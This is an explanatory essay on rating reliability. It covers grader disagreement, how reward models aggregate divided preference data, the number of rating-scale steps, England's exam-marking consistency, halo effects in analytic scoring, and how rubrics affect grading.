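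The make-up of a small panel also varies by chance. A panel of ten might have seven argument graders, who would raise the street essay's average to 4.8, or seven organisation graders, who would lower it to 3.2. Part of what looks like unreliability is therefore a change in whose standards count. A larger random panel will more closely match the mix in the pool of graders, but that mix depends on who was recruited. A college that recruits only English teachers will get a different average from one that also recruits executives.

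Reporting the spread of the ratings along with the average would distinguish the street essay from the middling one, but not from the neat one, which has the same average and spread but divides the panel the opposite way. Only a separate average for each group of graders shows which group liked which essay. A college that has already decided to give argument and organisation equal weight doesn't need this detail, but the students do, since the writer of the street essay needs to know that half the readers got lost.

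### Hidden context in preference data

AI developers face the same problem when they collect comparisons from many people. The data used to train a reward model include the prompt and the two answers, but usually not who chose between them or what that person was looking for. In 2024 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell called such missing influences "hidden context". Examples include a grader's school of thought and whether a person was asked to choose the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

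When hidden context is present, fitting a single score with the Bradley–Terry model provably ranks the options as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins, and need not be the first choice of most voters.

The result follows from how the scores fit the data. Suppose people have compared every pair of works equally often, and each work can have any score. Training reduces the total penalty until no small change in any score would reduce it further. At that point, the number of wins that the model predicts for each work equals the number it actually had:

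sum over rivals j of P(i beats j) = sum over rivals j of the observed share of wins for i over j

The left side increases with the score of work i, so a work with a higher score must have a higher average win rate. Ranking by average win rate is the same as ranking by Borda count.

Suppose 60% of the graders on a panel care only about argument and 40% only about organisation. They compare the street essay (6 for argument, 2 for organisation), a balanced essay (5 for each) and a weak essay (2 for argument, 4 for organisation). The argument graders rank the street essay first, the balanced essay second and the weak essay last. The organisation graders rank the balanced essay first, the weak essay second and the street essay last.

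| Essay | Wins against street | Wins against balanced | Wins against weak | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Street | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Weak | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most graders prefer the street essay to each of the others, but the balanced essay gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that the balanced essay will beat the street essay 58% of the time, but it wins 40% of the time. So the score fails the order test for the whole panel as well as for the argument graders.

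Many people would be happy with this outcome, since every grader ranks the balanced essay first or second. But nobody chose the rule that produced it, and the outcome depends on which other essays are included. Without the weak essay, the street essay beats the balanced one 60% of the time and comes first. Developers could likewise change which of two good answers scores higher by adding poor answers to their comparisons, even if nobody's opinion of the two good answers has changed.

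Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they can pass over an option that beats every other by majority vote. They answer that developers usually have only one person judge each pair. Every observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, and the fitted order follows the number of rivals each answer beats, so an answer that beats all the others has to come first. When several people judge the same pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest recording only the majority's choice, which has the same effect. In the example, the street essay would then have two wins, the balanced essay one and the weak essay none.

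This makes the score follow the majority by discarding the minority's judgments. A 51% preference and a unanimous one get the same label, so the organisation graders have no effect on the score. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when each pair has a single judge, because the "majority" is then one person, who may belong to either school. Xiao and colleagues also show that standard training fails another test they propose, which is meant to check whether groups with different preferences are treated fairly.

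### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. If people with different aims would score an answer very differently, its range will be wide, and developers can train a chatbot to avoid answers that might score very badly. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this caution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

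Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond the Binary*, 2024) kept one score per answer and tried to make the gaps between scores reflect how much people disagree. They first tested an existing reward model on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimates with the model's predictions. The correlation was .80 for questions with one correct answer, such as what the capital of France is, and .57 for questions with several, such as which season is best.

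They then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, to imitate a group of people. If k of the ten judgements favour one answer, the pair gets a margin of

m = |k − 5| / 5

which is 1 when the judgements are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. In training, the penalty depends on the gap between the scores minus this margin, so the reward model has to push the scores further apart when everyone agrees. The correlation for prompts with several good answers rose from .57 to .63, and for prompts with one correct answer it hardly changed. This is modest evidence, because there were only 106 prompts of the first kind and the "user preferences" were three people's guesses about other people.

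Even a perfectly calibrated gap between two scores can show that a choice is close without showing whether people are indifferent or divided. In two of their examples, the retrained model was asked for the best season and gave "fall" a 52% chance of beating "autumn" and a 62% chance of beating "summer". Both figures are fairly close to even, but for different reasons. "Fall" and "autumn" name the same season, so nobody has any reason to prefer one to the other, while people who love summer and people who love autumn really disagree.

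Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used real disagreement in a larger experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five scales, including toxicity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. On average about three people rated each answer, and they gave it different ratings in 85% of cases.

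The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling these differences. The figures are changes in a toxicity score relative to the untrained models, so a larger fall is better.

| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---:|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
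| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that developers shouldn't filter it out. The comparison with majority voting supports this. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, a majority vote records 1 and discards the 5, while the average, rounded to the nearest step, is 2. But averaging also reduces the ratings to one number, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against majority voting than against using a single score.

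Requiring full agreement may also have produced a poor result simply because it left less training data. People disagreed about 85% of the time, so that training set kept only about 15% of the answers, and models usually learn less from less data. The toxicity results are also limited because a language model measured them, and its judgements matched those of human experts 85% of the time. A fall in toxicity also doesn't show that a model reflects the views of everyone who rated the answers.

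Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035. This difference is real but only about a seventh as large as the effect of training on all the ratings. Keeping a separate score for each group would still leave most of the disagreement, which is within the groups. Women agreed with one another about toxicity at only .38, and so did men, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

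## How much a single rating can carry

A finer scale gives people more information about an essay only if graders can score it that precisely. A grader who can't decide between a 4 and a 5 for the street essay would probably welcome a 4.5, and a 100-point scale would let them choose between 72 and 73. But people learn little about the essay's merit from these finer scores if other graders would score it differently.

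### From two steps to 101

*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports that in the 1950s the psychologist A. W. Bendig found rating scales about equally reliable with two to nine steps but less reliable with 11. P. M. Symonds had recommended seven steps in 1924, and W. R. Garner suggested in 1960 that raters convey the most information with more than 20. In 1971 Michael Matell and Jacob Jacoby tested scales with up to 19 steps and thought that two might be enough.

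Preston and Colman compared rating scales of different lengths by asking 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of it, such as the promptness of the service, on ten scales with 2 to 11 steps and on another that ran from 0 to 100. They also gave an overall rating out of 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

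| Steps | Reliability on retest | Correlation with overall rating | "Allowed you to express your feelings" (0–100) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | .88 | .83 | 18 |
| 3 | .86 | .82 | 40 |
| 5 | .91 | .87 | 64 |
| 7 | .93 | .87 | 69 |
| 9 | .94 | .89 | 73 |
| 11 | .92 | .88 | 73 |
| 101 | .90 | .89 | 79 |

Scales with two to four steps did worst, and adding steps beyond about seven helped little. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten steps. But the differences are small, and those in the correlation with the overall rating could all be due to chance. The scales differed most in how people felt about them. People thought the 101-step scale expressed their feelings best, yet they repeated their ratings less consistently on it than on the nine-step scale.

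Preston and Colman's experiment probably makes short scales look better than they would for a single rating. For the correlation with the overall rating, they added up each person's five ratings. The total of five two-step ratings can take six values, while a single one can take only two. The retest also measured whether people agreed with themselves. A grader who always marks down essays that delay their main claim would score well on such a test, however much other graders disagreed.

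### Why the gains level off

A rating scale rounds the grader's impression to the nearest step, and this rounding matters less as the steps get narrower. Once the steps are fairly narrow, halving their width cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter. If a grader's impressions of a pile of essays follow a bell curve, and the steps are placed to lose as little as possible, two steps preserve 64% of the variation in the impressions, three preserve 81%, five 92%, seven 96% and nine 97%. Adding steps beyond seven can therefore recover at most the remaining 4%.

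Disagreement between graders makes that 4% matter even less. Suppose two graders' impressions correlate at .31, the typical figure in Diederich and colleagues' study of 53 readers. Their ratings would correlate at about .20 on a two-step scale and .30 on a seven-step scale, and adding more steps could raise this only to .31.

Computer simulations have found the same pattern. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated scales with 2 to 100 steps and found that agreement between raters rose steadily up to seven steps and then hardly at all. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) simulated answers to 30 questions and recommended between four and seven steps. But simulated raters never get confused by a long scale, so these results mainly show the effect of rounding.

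People can reliably tell apart only a limited number of levels of a single quality. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people had to identify a stimulus without another to compare it with. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but they made many mistakes with 14. However many tones the experimenters used, a listener's answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six pitches apart. The average across the qualities Miller reviewed, including loudness, saltiness and size, was 2.6 bits, or about six and a half levels.

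Miller's limit may not apply to essays, though it is often given as the reason for seven-step scales. The limit varied with the quality being judged, and people could distinguish at least ten positions of a pointer along a line. It also applies to stimuli that differ in only one respect. When tones differed in six respects and listeners judged each respect separately, their answers conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 tones. Essays also differ in many respects, but an overall rating has to combine all of those differences into one position on a single scale.

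Researchers also disagree about whether extra steps can do harm. MeasuringU, a research consultancy, quotes the psychometrician Jum Nunnally as saying that "the advantage always is with using more rather than fewer steps". Nunnally accepted that people rate less consistently on longer scales, but thought the useful differences between ratings also grow. Lozano and colleagues warn against offering more steps than people can tell apart. The drop in reliability on Preston and Colman's 101-step scale seems to support this warning, but the format may have caused it, because people wrote down a number on that scale and circled one on the others.

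The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. An information-theoretic measure rises with every distinction that can be read from the ratings, while a correlation changes little when the distinctions are small. Preston and Colman think the choice of task also explains some of the conflict, because some researchers asked about real experiences, some asked about abstract ideas, and some used simulations. None of these experiments involved grading essays, so they can't show that seven is the right number of steps for a rubric, but they suggest that going from seven to a hundred adds very little.

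### From reliability to bits

Nine equally common ratings could carry log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. To find out how much of this concerns the merit of the work, suppose that each rating is the sum of two independent parts that both follow bell curves. One part is shared merit, the standard that graders have in common. The other is everything particular to one rating, including the grader's mood and personal tastes. If their variances are M and E, the reliability of a rating is

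ρ = M / (M + E)

The uncertainty in a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance V is ½ log₂(2πeV) bits. Before anyone knows an essay's merit, the variance of its rating is M + E. Once the merit is known, only E remains. The mutual information between rating and merit is the difference between the two uncertainties:

½ log₂(2πe(M + E)) − ½ log₂(2πeE) = ½ log₂((M + E) / E) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ)

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so this is also how much we can learn about the merit from the rating. At a reliability of .31, one rating carries 0.27 bits. The table combines the formula with the Spearman–Brown formula to show what happens when more graders rate the same essay, assuming their individual departures from the shared standard are unrelated.

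| Graders averaged | Reliability | Bits about shared merit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | .31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | .47 | 0.46 |
| 9 | .80 | 1.16 |
| 20 | .90 | 1.66 |
| 53 | .96 | 2.32 |

Each bit of information halves the range in which an essay's merit probably lies. A single rating, at 0.27 bits, narrows that range by only 17%, and the average of nine graders' ratings narrows it by 55%. Reaching 3.17 bits would take a reliability of .988, which would require about 178 graders. Once a panel is large, each further bit requires about four times as many graders.

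A nine-step rating from one of Diederich's readers could hold nearly 12 times as much information as it carried about shared merit. Some of the remaining capacity may have gone to the reader's own stable tastes, which are informative only to someone who knows the reader.

The formula gives an upper limit for ratings on a scale with steps, because rounding can only lose information. If half the essays pass and half fail, a pass or fail from a reader with a reliability of .31 gives about 0.16 bits of information about shared merit. An infinitely fine scale would raise this to 0.27, while keeping pass or fail and adding a second such reader would raise it to about 0.29. A school that wants to know more about an essay's shared merit should therefore add a grader before it adds steps to the scale.

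Extra steps on the grading scale are more useful for reporting a panel's average than for recording one reader's score. Twenty readers together can supply 1.66 bits of information, and a pass or fail can hold at most one bit. Individual readers could use a coarse scale, but the college should keep the decimal places in their average.

### Treating steps as distances

Averaging ratings requires an assumption about how far apart the steps are. Suppose two graders each give one essay a 3, while another essay gets a 1 and a 4. The first essay has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Now suppose the school renumbers the top step from 4 to 8. The steps are in the same order and no grader has changed their mind, but the second essay now has the higher average, 4.5 against 3.

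An ordinal scale only puts grades in order, so choosing numbers to label them means judging how much each step matters. With the usual labels, falling from 3 to 1 lowers an essay's score twice as much as rising from 3 to 4 raises it. That may be right for safety instructions, where a serious failure matters more than brilliance, but wrong for a literary prize.

Some comparisons of average scores come out the same whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as better grades get higher numbers. If one essay gets a 2 and a 4 and another gets a 3 and a 4, the second will always have the higher average, because its lower grade is better and the higher grades are equal. Changing the numbers can reverse a result only if, when each essay's grades are sorted from lowest to highest and compared position by position, each essay is ahead in at least one position. This often happens when graders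 disagree about one essay and agree about the other.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the name for scales such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data (68 articles, according to *Ordinal Models*) treated the steps on the scale as equal. Liddell and Kruschke found that this practice can produce differences where there are none, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups.

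Average ratings can put two essays in the opposite order from graders' average impressions because a scale has a top step. Suppose graders' impressions of each essay follow a bell curve, and graders round each impression to the nearest step from 1 to 5, so anything above 5 becomes a 5. Impressions of the first essay average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 3, and those of the second average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first essay's average rating is only about 3.9, compared with 4.5 for the second, because low impressions still pull its average down while impressions above 5 are cut off.

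Averaging more ratings only makes the wrong average more precise, as Liddell and Kruschke also showed. They recommend the ordered-probit model, which assumes that graders' impressions follow a bell curve and estimates where graders draw the lines between steps. Researchers can check whether the model fits the observed share of ratings at each step. But when one essay divides graders and another doesn't, the model's comparison of the two still depends on the bell-curve assumption. A college that wants to reward or punish divisive essays has to decide for itself how much each step is worth, because the ratings don't determine that.

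### The chance of getting the right grade

Exams combine many small ratings into one grade, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has measured how often that grade depends on who did the marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, November 2018) studied GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 or 18.

Examiners mark most papers on a screen, often one question at a time. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a "definitive mark" for each. The exam boards then mix these "seeds" into the answers other examiners mark, typically about one in 20. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds, so the boards can compare their marks with the definitive ones and stop anyone whose marks differ too much.

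Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. Hardly any involved marking a candidate's whole exam twice. For each question, they calculated the average and variance of the differences from the definitive mark. They added these up across all the questions in a qualification, assuming that errors on different questions are unrelated, and used the totals to estimate how often a candidate would get the grade that the definitive marks would have produced.

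The chance ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Mathematics has many short questions with a correct answer, while English has essays.

An invented exam shows how ordinary differences in marking can have such large effects. Suppose each grade covers ten marks, candidates are spread evenly across the marks, and an examiner's total differs from the definitive total by a random error with a standard deviation of 5. A candidate in the middle of a grade has a 68% chance of getting that grade, and one right on a boundary has about a 48% chance. The average over all candidates is about 0.61. If the standard deviation is 2, the average rises to about 0.84, although candidates on a boundary still have only a 50% chance. As long as the error is well below the width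 of a grade, the chance of getting a different grade is roughly

0.8 × (standard deviation of the error) / (width of a grade)

Adding papers together helps because some of the errors cancel. With three papers like the first, the grades become 30 marks wide, but the standard deviation of the total error rises only from 5 to 8.7. The chance of receiving the definitive grade rises from 0.61 to 0.77. Rhead and colleagues likewise found that whole qualifications were graded more consistently than their individual papers.

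Using fewer, broader grades would also improve consistency, but by reporting less about each student. If the grades in the invented exam were 20 marks wide instead of ten, the chance of getting the definitive grade would be 0.80. If everybody got the same grade, the exam would be perfectly consistent, but colleges would learn nothing from it. The chance of getting the definitive grade is therefore useful for comparing markers, but a poor measure of how much information a grade gives.

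Being within one grade is also a weak standard, because a medical school that requires three As won't accept a B in place of one. In the version of the invented exam where 39% of candidates get a different grade from the definitive one, 99% are still within one grade of it.

Rhead and colleagues' estimates depend on which answers the senior examiners choose as seeds. Too many easy seeds would make the marking look more consistent than it is, and too many hard ones less consistent. Some examiners may also remember a seed's definitive mark. The study covers only marking, but other things can affect a grade. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) notes that a student might have got a different grade on a cooler day, or if the question had been about Macduff instead of Lady Macbeth.

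### Wrong grades and legitimate ones

Dennis Sherwood, a consultant, weighted the study's results by the number of candidates in each subject and concluded in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* that about 25% of grades differ from the definitive one. That would be about 200,000 of the A level grades and 1.3 million of the GCSE grades awarded in the summer of 2018. The study covered 14 subjects at this level, so the national totals are based on the assumption that the others are similar.

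Sherwood calls a grade wrong if a senior examiner would have changed it. He argues that this happens because a script has no single correct mark, not because marking is careless. Marks of 53, 54 and 55 might all be reasonable for the same script. If a grade begins at 55, the candidate's grade depends on which examiner marked it.

He also describes the figures as the chance that two different examiners would give the same grade, which makes marking sound more consistent than it is. The study compared examiners with the definitive mark, and two ordinary examiners agree with each other less often because both depart from that mark. In the invented exam with an error of 5 marks, an examiner matches the definitive grade 61% of the time, but two examiners match each other about 49% of the time.

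Ofqual rejected the word "wrong", and its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) says that there is no single right mark for every answer, especially in essay subjects, and that more than one grade can legitimately reflect a student's performance. In an example from Ofqual's earlier post, an essay falls between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". If some examiners give it 7 and others 8, neither mark is an error. The definitive mark is only one of the legitimate marks, and a study that accepted all of them would report higher figures.

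Sherwood (2019), in *Dear Ofqual…*, asked why the certificate shows only one grade if several are legitimate. Ofqual's argument is a good defence of the examiners, who may all have applied the mark scheme properly. But it doesn't help a student who missed a university place because of a grade when another examiner would legitimately have given a higher one, or the university, which may treat two students differently although their exams give no good reason to.

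Both sides have also cited figures from appeals, which can't settle the dispute. Curnock Cook's *How reliable are exam grades?* defends the system partly on the grounds that reviews and corrections changed only about 1% of AS and A level grades in a year. But most grades are never challenged. Sherwood's *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* (2025) reports that students and schools challenged 4.6% of grades in the summer of 2025, and that 24.1% of those challenges succeeded. People are more likely to challenge a grade that looks doubtful or just misses a boundary, so this doesn't mean that 24% of all grades were wrong. Under the current rules, reviewers may correct a marking error but may not replace one legitimate mark with another, so successful appeals don't show how often legitimate marks for the same work fall on different sides of a grade boundary.

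The 2018 figures address that question more directly, but Ofqual has not published such figures regularly. After the 2024 exams, Sherwood complained in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual had published them for whole qualifications only once.

One remedy is to report a mark with a margin, such as Ofqual's example of "173 [+/- 4]" in place of a B. This would show a university that applicants with 172 and 175 are practically level. But Ofqual warns that universities would still set their own cut-offs. When it consulted on the idea before reforming GCSEs, 84% of respondents wanted to keep grades. Curnock Cook thinks reporting marks would create more boundaries for students to worry about. A margin would make a university's decision more honest, but it wouldn't help the university tell which applicant was better.

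In the invented exam, averaging two examiners' marks raises the chance of awarding the definitive grade from 0.61 to 0.72 if their errors are unrelated. Curnock Cook considers having people mark everything twice too expensive, and suggests that AI could provide the second mark at a fraction of the cost. The gain would be smaller if the AI had learned to make the same errors as the examiners.

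## Whether separate criteria carry separate information

A school could ask its examiner for more detail instead of paying a second one. Giving the street essay 6 for argument and 2 for organisation seems to tell the student much more than giving it a single 4. But the separate scores add little if they nearly always rise and fall together, and they mislead the student if another grader would find different strengths and weaknesses.

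### The halo effect

Ratings on different criteria can correlate because good writers tend to be good at most things, or because a grader's overall impression influences every rating. Psychologists call the second the halo effect. The name comes from Thorndike (1920), who in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* described how raters spread "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" over particular qualities. The old textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge of 137 aviation cadets, whose ratings of intelligence correlated at .64 with character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. It is hard to believe that intelligence and physique were so closely related, but the correlations can't show how much of the pattern was halo, because nobody knew how closely these qualities really went together.

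Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), who worked for the testing company Pearson, avoided this problem in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* by assigning each criterion to a separate group of graders. They used 2,000 pieces of explanatory writing on a topic for seventh-graders. Four groups of 40 graders each rated a different criterion from 0 to 3: ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group rated all four. Two graders from each group rated every piece, and the researchers added their ratings together.

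| Criteria | Correlation, different graders | Correlation, same graders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideas and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Ideas and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Ideas and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation was higher when the same graders rated both criteria. In the group that rated all four criteria, scores for ideas correlated at .73 with the same graders' scores for organisation, but at .61 with other graders' scores for ideas. Scores were therefore more alike when they shared a grader than when they shared a criterion. Lai and colleagues didn't assign graders to groups at random, but graders agreed with each other about equally often in the groups that rated one criterion and the group that rated all four.

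Halo doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the criteria also correlate substantially when different graders rate them. These correlations would have been higher if the graders had been more consistent. When two people rated the same criterion and nothing else, their ratings correlated at only .47 to .55, and such random error also weakens the correlations between criteria. Statisticians correct for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two criteria's reliabilities. The corrected correlations among ideas, organisation and voice are .84 to .96, while those between conventions and the other three are .61 to .76. This fits Lai and colleagues' conclusion that the ratings distinguish two qualities at best.

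Even this design can't remove every kind of halo. Someone who rates only organisation still reads the whole essay, and may rate it higher because the ideas are good. If all graders do this, the ratings for organisation partly measure ideas.

*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) reports even closer relationships between criteria in 930 essays by people learning English. For most essays, one group of graders rated development and organisation, and another rated vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. After correction for error, scores for development and vocabulary correlated at .93 or more, although different people had usually rated them. Scores for development and organisation correlated at .99 on one essay question and .95 on the other.

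Much of this overlap was related to essay length. An essay's word count correlated at about .9 with its overall rating. When Lee and colleagues compared essays of similar length, the uncorrected correlations between criteria fell from a range of .66 to .89 to a range of .15 to .69. Graders may reward length on every criterion. It may also be that people who know more English write both more and better in a fixed time, in which case controlling for length also removes some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

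### How many scores a rubric gives

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, and every pair of ratings correlates at 0.8. If each rating has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. Statisticians can replace the five ratings with five uncorrelated combinations of them, called principal components, and put as much of the variation as possible into the first. Here the first component is a rescaled average of the ratings. Its variance is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, or 84% of the total, and each of the other four has a variance of 0.2.

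A common way to count the effective number of independent scores is to square the sum of these variances and divide by the sum of their squares:

5² / (4.2² + 4 × 0.2²) = 25 / 17.8 = 1.4

Five criteria would amount to 5 independent scores if they were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. By the same formula, the six ratings in Lee and colleagues' study amounted to about 1.5 independent scores on one of the essay questions. The four ratings in Lai and colleagues' study amounted to 1.7 when the same graders gave them all and 2.1 when different graders did. But the formula counts random error as separate information. Correcting the correlations for that error lowers the 2.1 to about 1.3.

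These figures summarise many essays together, so they don't rule out a few writers with very uneven skills. They also depend on who wrote the essays. A test that mixes beginners with fluent writers produces high correlations between criteria, because fluent writers do better on all of them. The correlations would be lower in a class where everyone's English was about equally good.

### Whether a profile would come out the same twice

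A student who receives separate ratings will want to know which is lower, and by how much. This depends on the gap between two ratings, which is usually less reliable than either of them. Suppose ratings for argument and organisation each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .8, and correlate at .7. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, only 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2 of this comes from real differences between the skills, so the gap has a reliability of 0.2/0.6, or .33. In general,

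reliability of the gap = (r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the average reliability of the two ratings and c is the correlation between them. Subtracting one rating from the other removes what they have in common, which is mostly real ability, and leaves the errors of both.

At a reliability of .33, two thirds of the variation in students' gaps is noise. If the true gaps and the noise both follow a bell curve, the higher rating goes to the student's stronger skill about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second, independent grading would give the same skill the higher rating only 61% of the time.

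Whether the gap between two ratings is reliable depends heavily on which criteria the teacher compares. On one of Lee and colleagues' questions, ratings for development and organisation had reliabilities of .88 and .82 but correlated at .84, so the gap between them had a reliability of only about .07. Development and mechanics correlated at .66, so their gap had a reliability of about .57. With ratings like these, a teacher could tell some students that their spelling and punctuation lag behind their ideas, but could almost never show reliably that a student was better at development than organisation, or the reverse. Those two criteria resemble the two on which the street essay differs most.

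Lai and colleagues' correlations allow a more direct check, because two separate sets of graders rated the same writing. The gap between the ideas and organisation scores from one set of graders correlates at only .29 with the same gap from the other set. For ideas and conventions, the correlation is .40. Each score combined two people's ratings, so the gaps between a single teacher's scores would be even less reliable.

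Very large gaps are more trustworthy than these averages suggest. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the gap has a reliability of .33 and the average student has no gap. A one-point gap then has a 78% chance of pointing in the right direction. A four-point gap, like the street essay's 6 and 2, would be extremely rare and almost certainly point in the right direction, but the best estimate of the real difference would be only 1.3 points.

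A teacher can also improve a profile by collecting more writing. If a student's strengths stay the same and the errors are unrelated from one essay to the next, averaging the gaps across eight essays raises their reliability from .33 to .80. A profile therefore suits a year's work better than a single essay.

Lee and colleagues were more hopeful about individual profiles. They picked out test-takers whose ratings didn't fit a model with a single ability, sorted them into five typical patterns and saw some potential for reporting profiles. However, choosing the most uneven sets of ratings also selects those that are uneven by chance, and the sorting method will produce groups whether or not real ones exist. A better test would have new graders rate the same essays and check whether the patterns reappear.

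Computers can avoid one cause of the problem by measuring each criterion from different features of the text. *Modeling Writing Traits in a Formative Essay Corpus*, an ETS study of 1.37 million submissions to an online writing service, reports that many such measures are about as reliable as the computer's overall score. But the difference between two reliable measures can still be unreliable if they correlate closely. A consistent measure of organisation is also useful only if it matches what teachers mean by the term.

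### What changes when graders get a rubric

If halo is the problem, a rubric might help by making graders consider each criterion in turn. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested this with more than 300 students of education and business, many of whom were working teachers. The researchers wrote two essays in response to a question about economic globalisation, a polished one that didn't answer the question and one that answered it fully but had 20 errors of structure, spelling and grammar. Each person marked one essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that allowed only 10 points for mechanics.

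| Essay | Graders | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polished, off the question | Education | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Polished, off the question | Business | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Full answer, with errors | Education | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Full answer, with errors | Business | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

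The rubric lowered the marks and made graders disagree more. The wider spread might have been acceptable if the rubric had also helped graders separate the good answer from the bad one, but it shifted both groups' marks away from the full answer and towards the polished but bad essay. With the rubric, the education students' preference for the polished essay rose from 6.8 points to 9.5, and the business students' preference for the full answer fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

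The ratings for separate criteria show a clear halo effect. The polished essay cited no sources, yet graders gave it an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for citations. They also gave it 18.2 out of 25 for addressing the goals and implications of globalisation, while the essay that actually addressed them got 16.1. Spelling mistakes should have lowered the full answer's score by at most 10 points, but they seem to have lowered its marks for content as well.

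Almost none of these graders had training in using the rubric, which Rezaei and Lovorn consider a likely reason for the result. Everyone also used the rubric the second time they graded, so some of the drop in marks may have come from rereading the essay. The essays were also extreme cases, since students who understand a subject usually write about it better.

Experienced teachers in *Rubrics in the classroom* (Jeong, 2015) took more notice of the rubric. Five English instructors at a Korean university graded 20 short essays without a rubric and explained their grades, mentioning grammar most often. Each then regraded five of the essays with a rubric that emphasised ideas, supporting detail and the author's voice, and 18 of the 25 grades changed. One teacher raised an essay from C+ to B+ because he now saw a personal voice in it. He also said that even when his grade stayed at B, it now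 meant something different to him.

Jeong's rubric therefore changed what the teachers looked for, but not how well they agreed. All five regraded two of the essays, and the average grades rose by 1.0 and 1.2 steps on a six-step scale. The spread of grades stayed the same for one essay and grew slightly for the other. Five teachers are too few to measure agreement precisely, and they explained the changes in interviews with the rubric's designer.

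Even experienced graders can use criteria differently. In 2016 Sue Bloxham and colleagues studied 24 experienced assessors at British universities and found that they differed in which criteria they noticed, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them. These differences go beyond the differences in taste among Diederich's readers, because assessors who agree that argument matters most can still disagree about whether an essay argues well.

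The broader evidence on rubrics is more favourable. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for the topic, and accompanied by sample work or training. They also thought rubrics could help students learn by making expectations clear. They did not find that using a rubric in itself makes judgements more valid.

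Even trained readers may not agree closely enough to support a profile of separate trait scores. Ross and LeGrand (2017), in *Assessing Writing Constructs*, studied 1,315 portfolios at the University of Pennsylvania. The student's instructor and an outside reader each scored the portfolio on a rubric with several traits. The two readers were within one step more than 90% of the time but gave the same score less than 70% of the time. One-step differences between readers may be good enough for a total, but they can reverse a student's apparent strength and weakness if the scores for those two traits are only one step apart.

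### How many reasons lie behind people's choices

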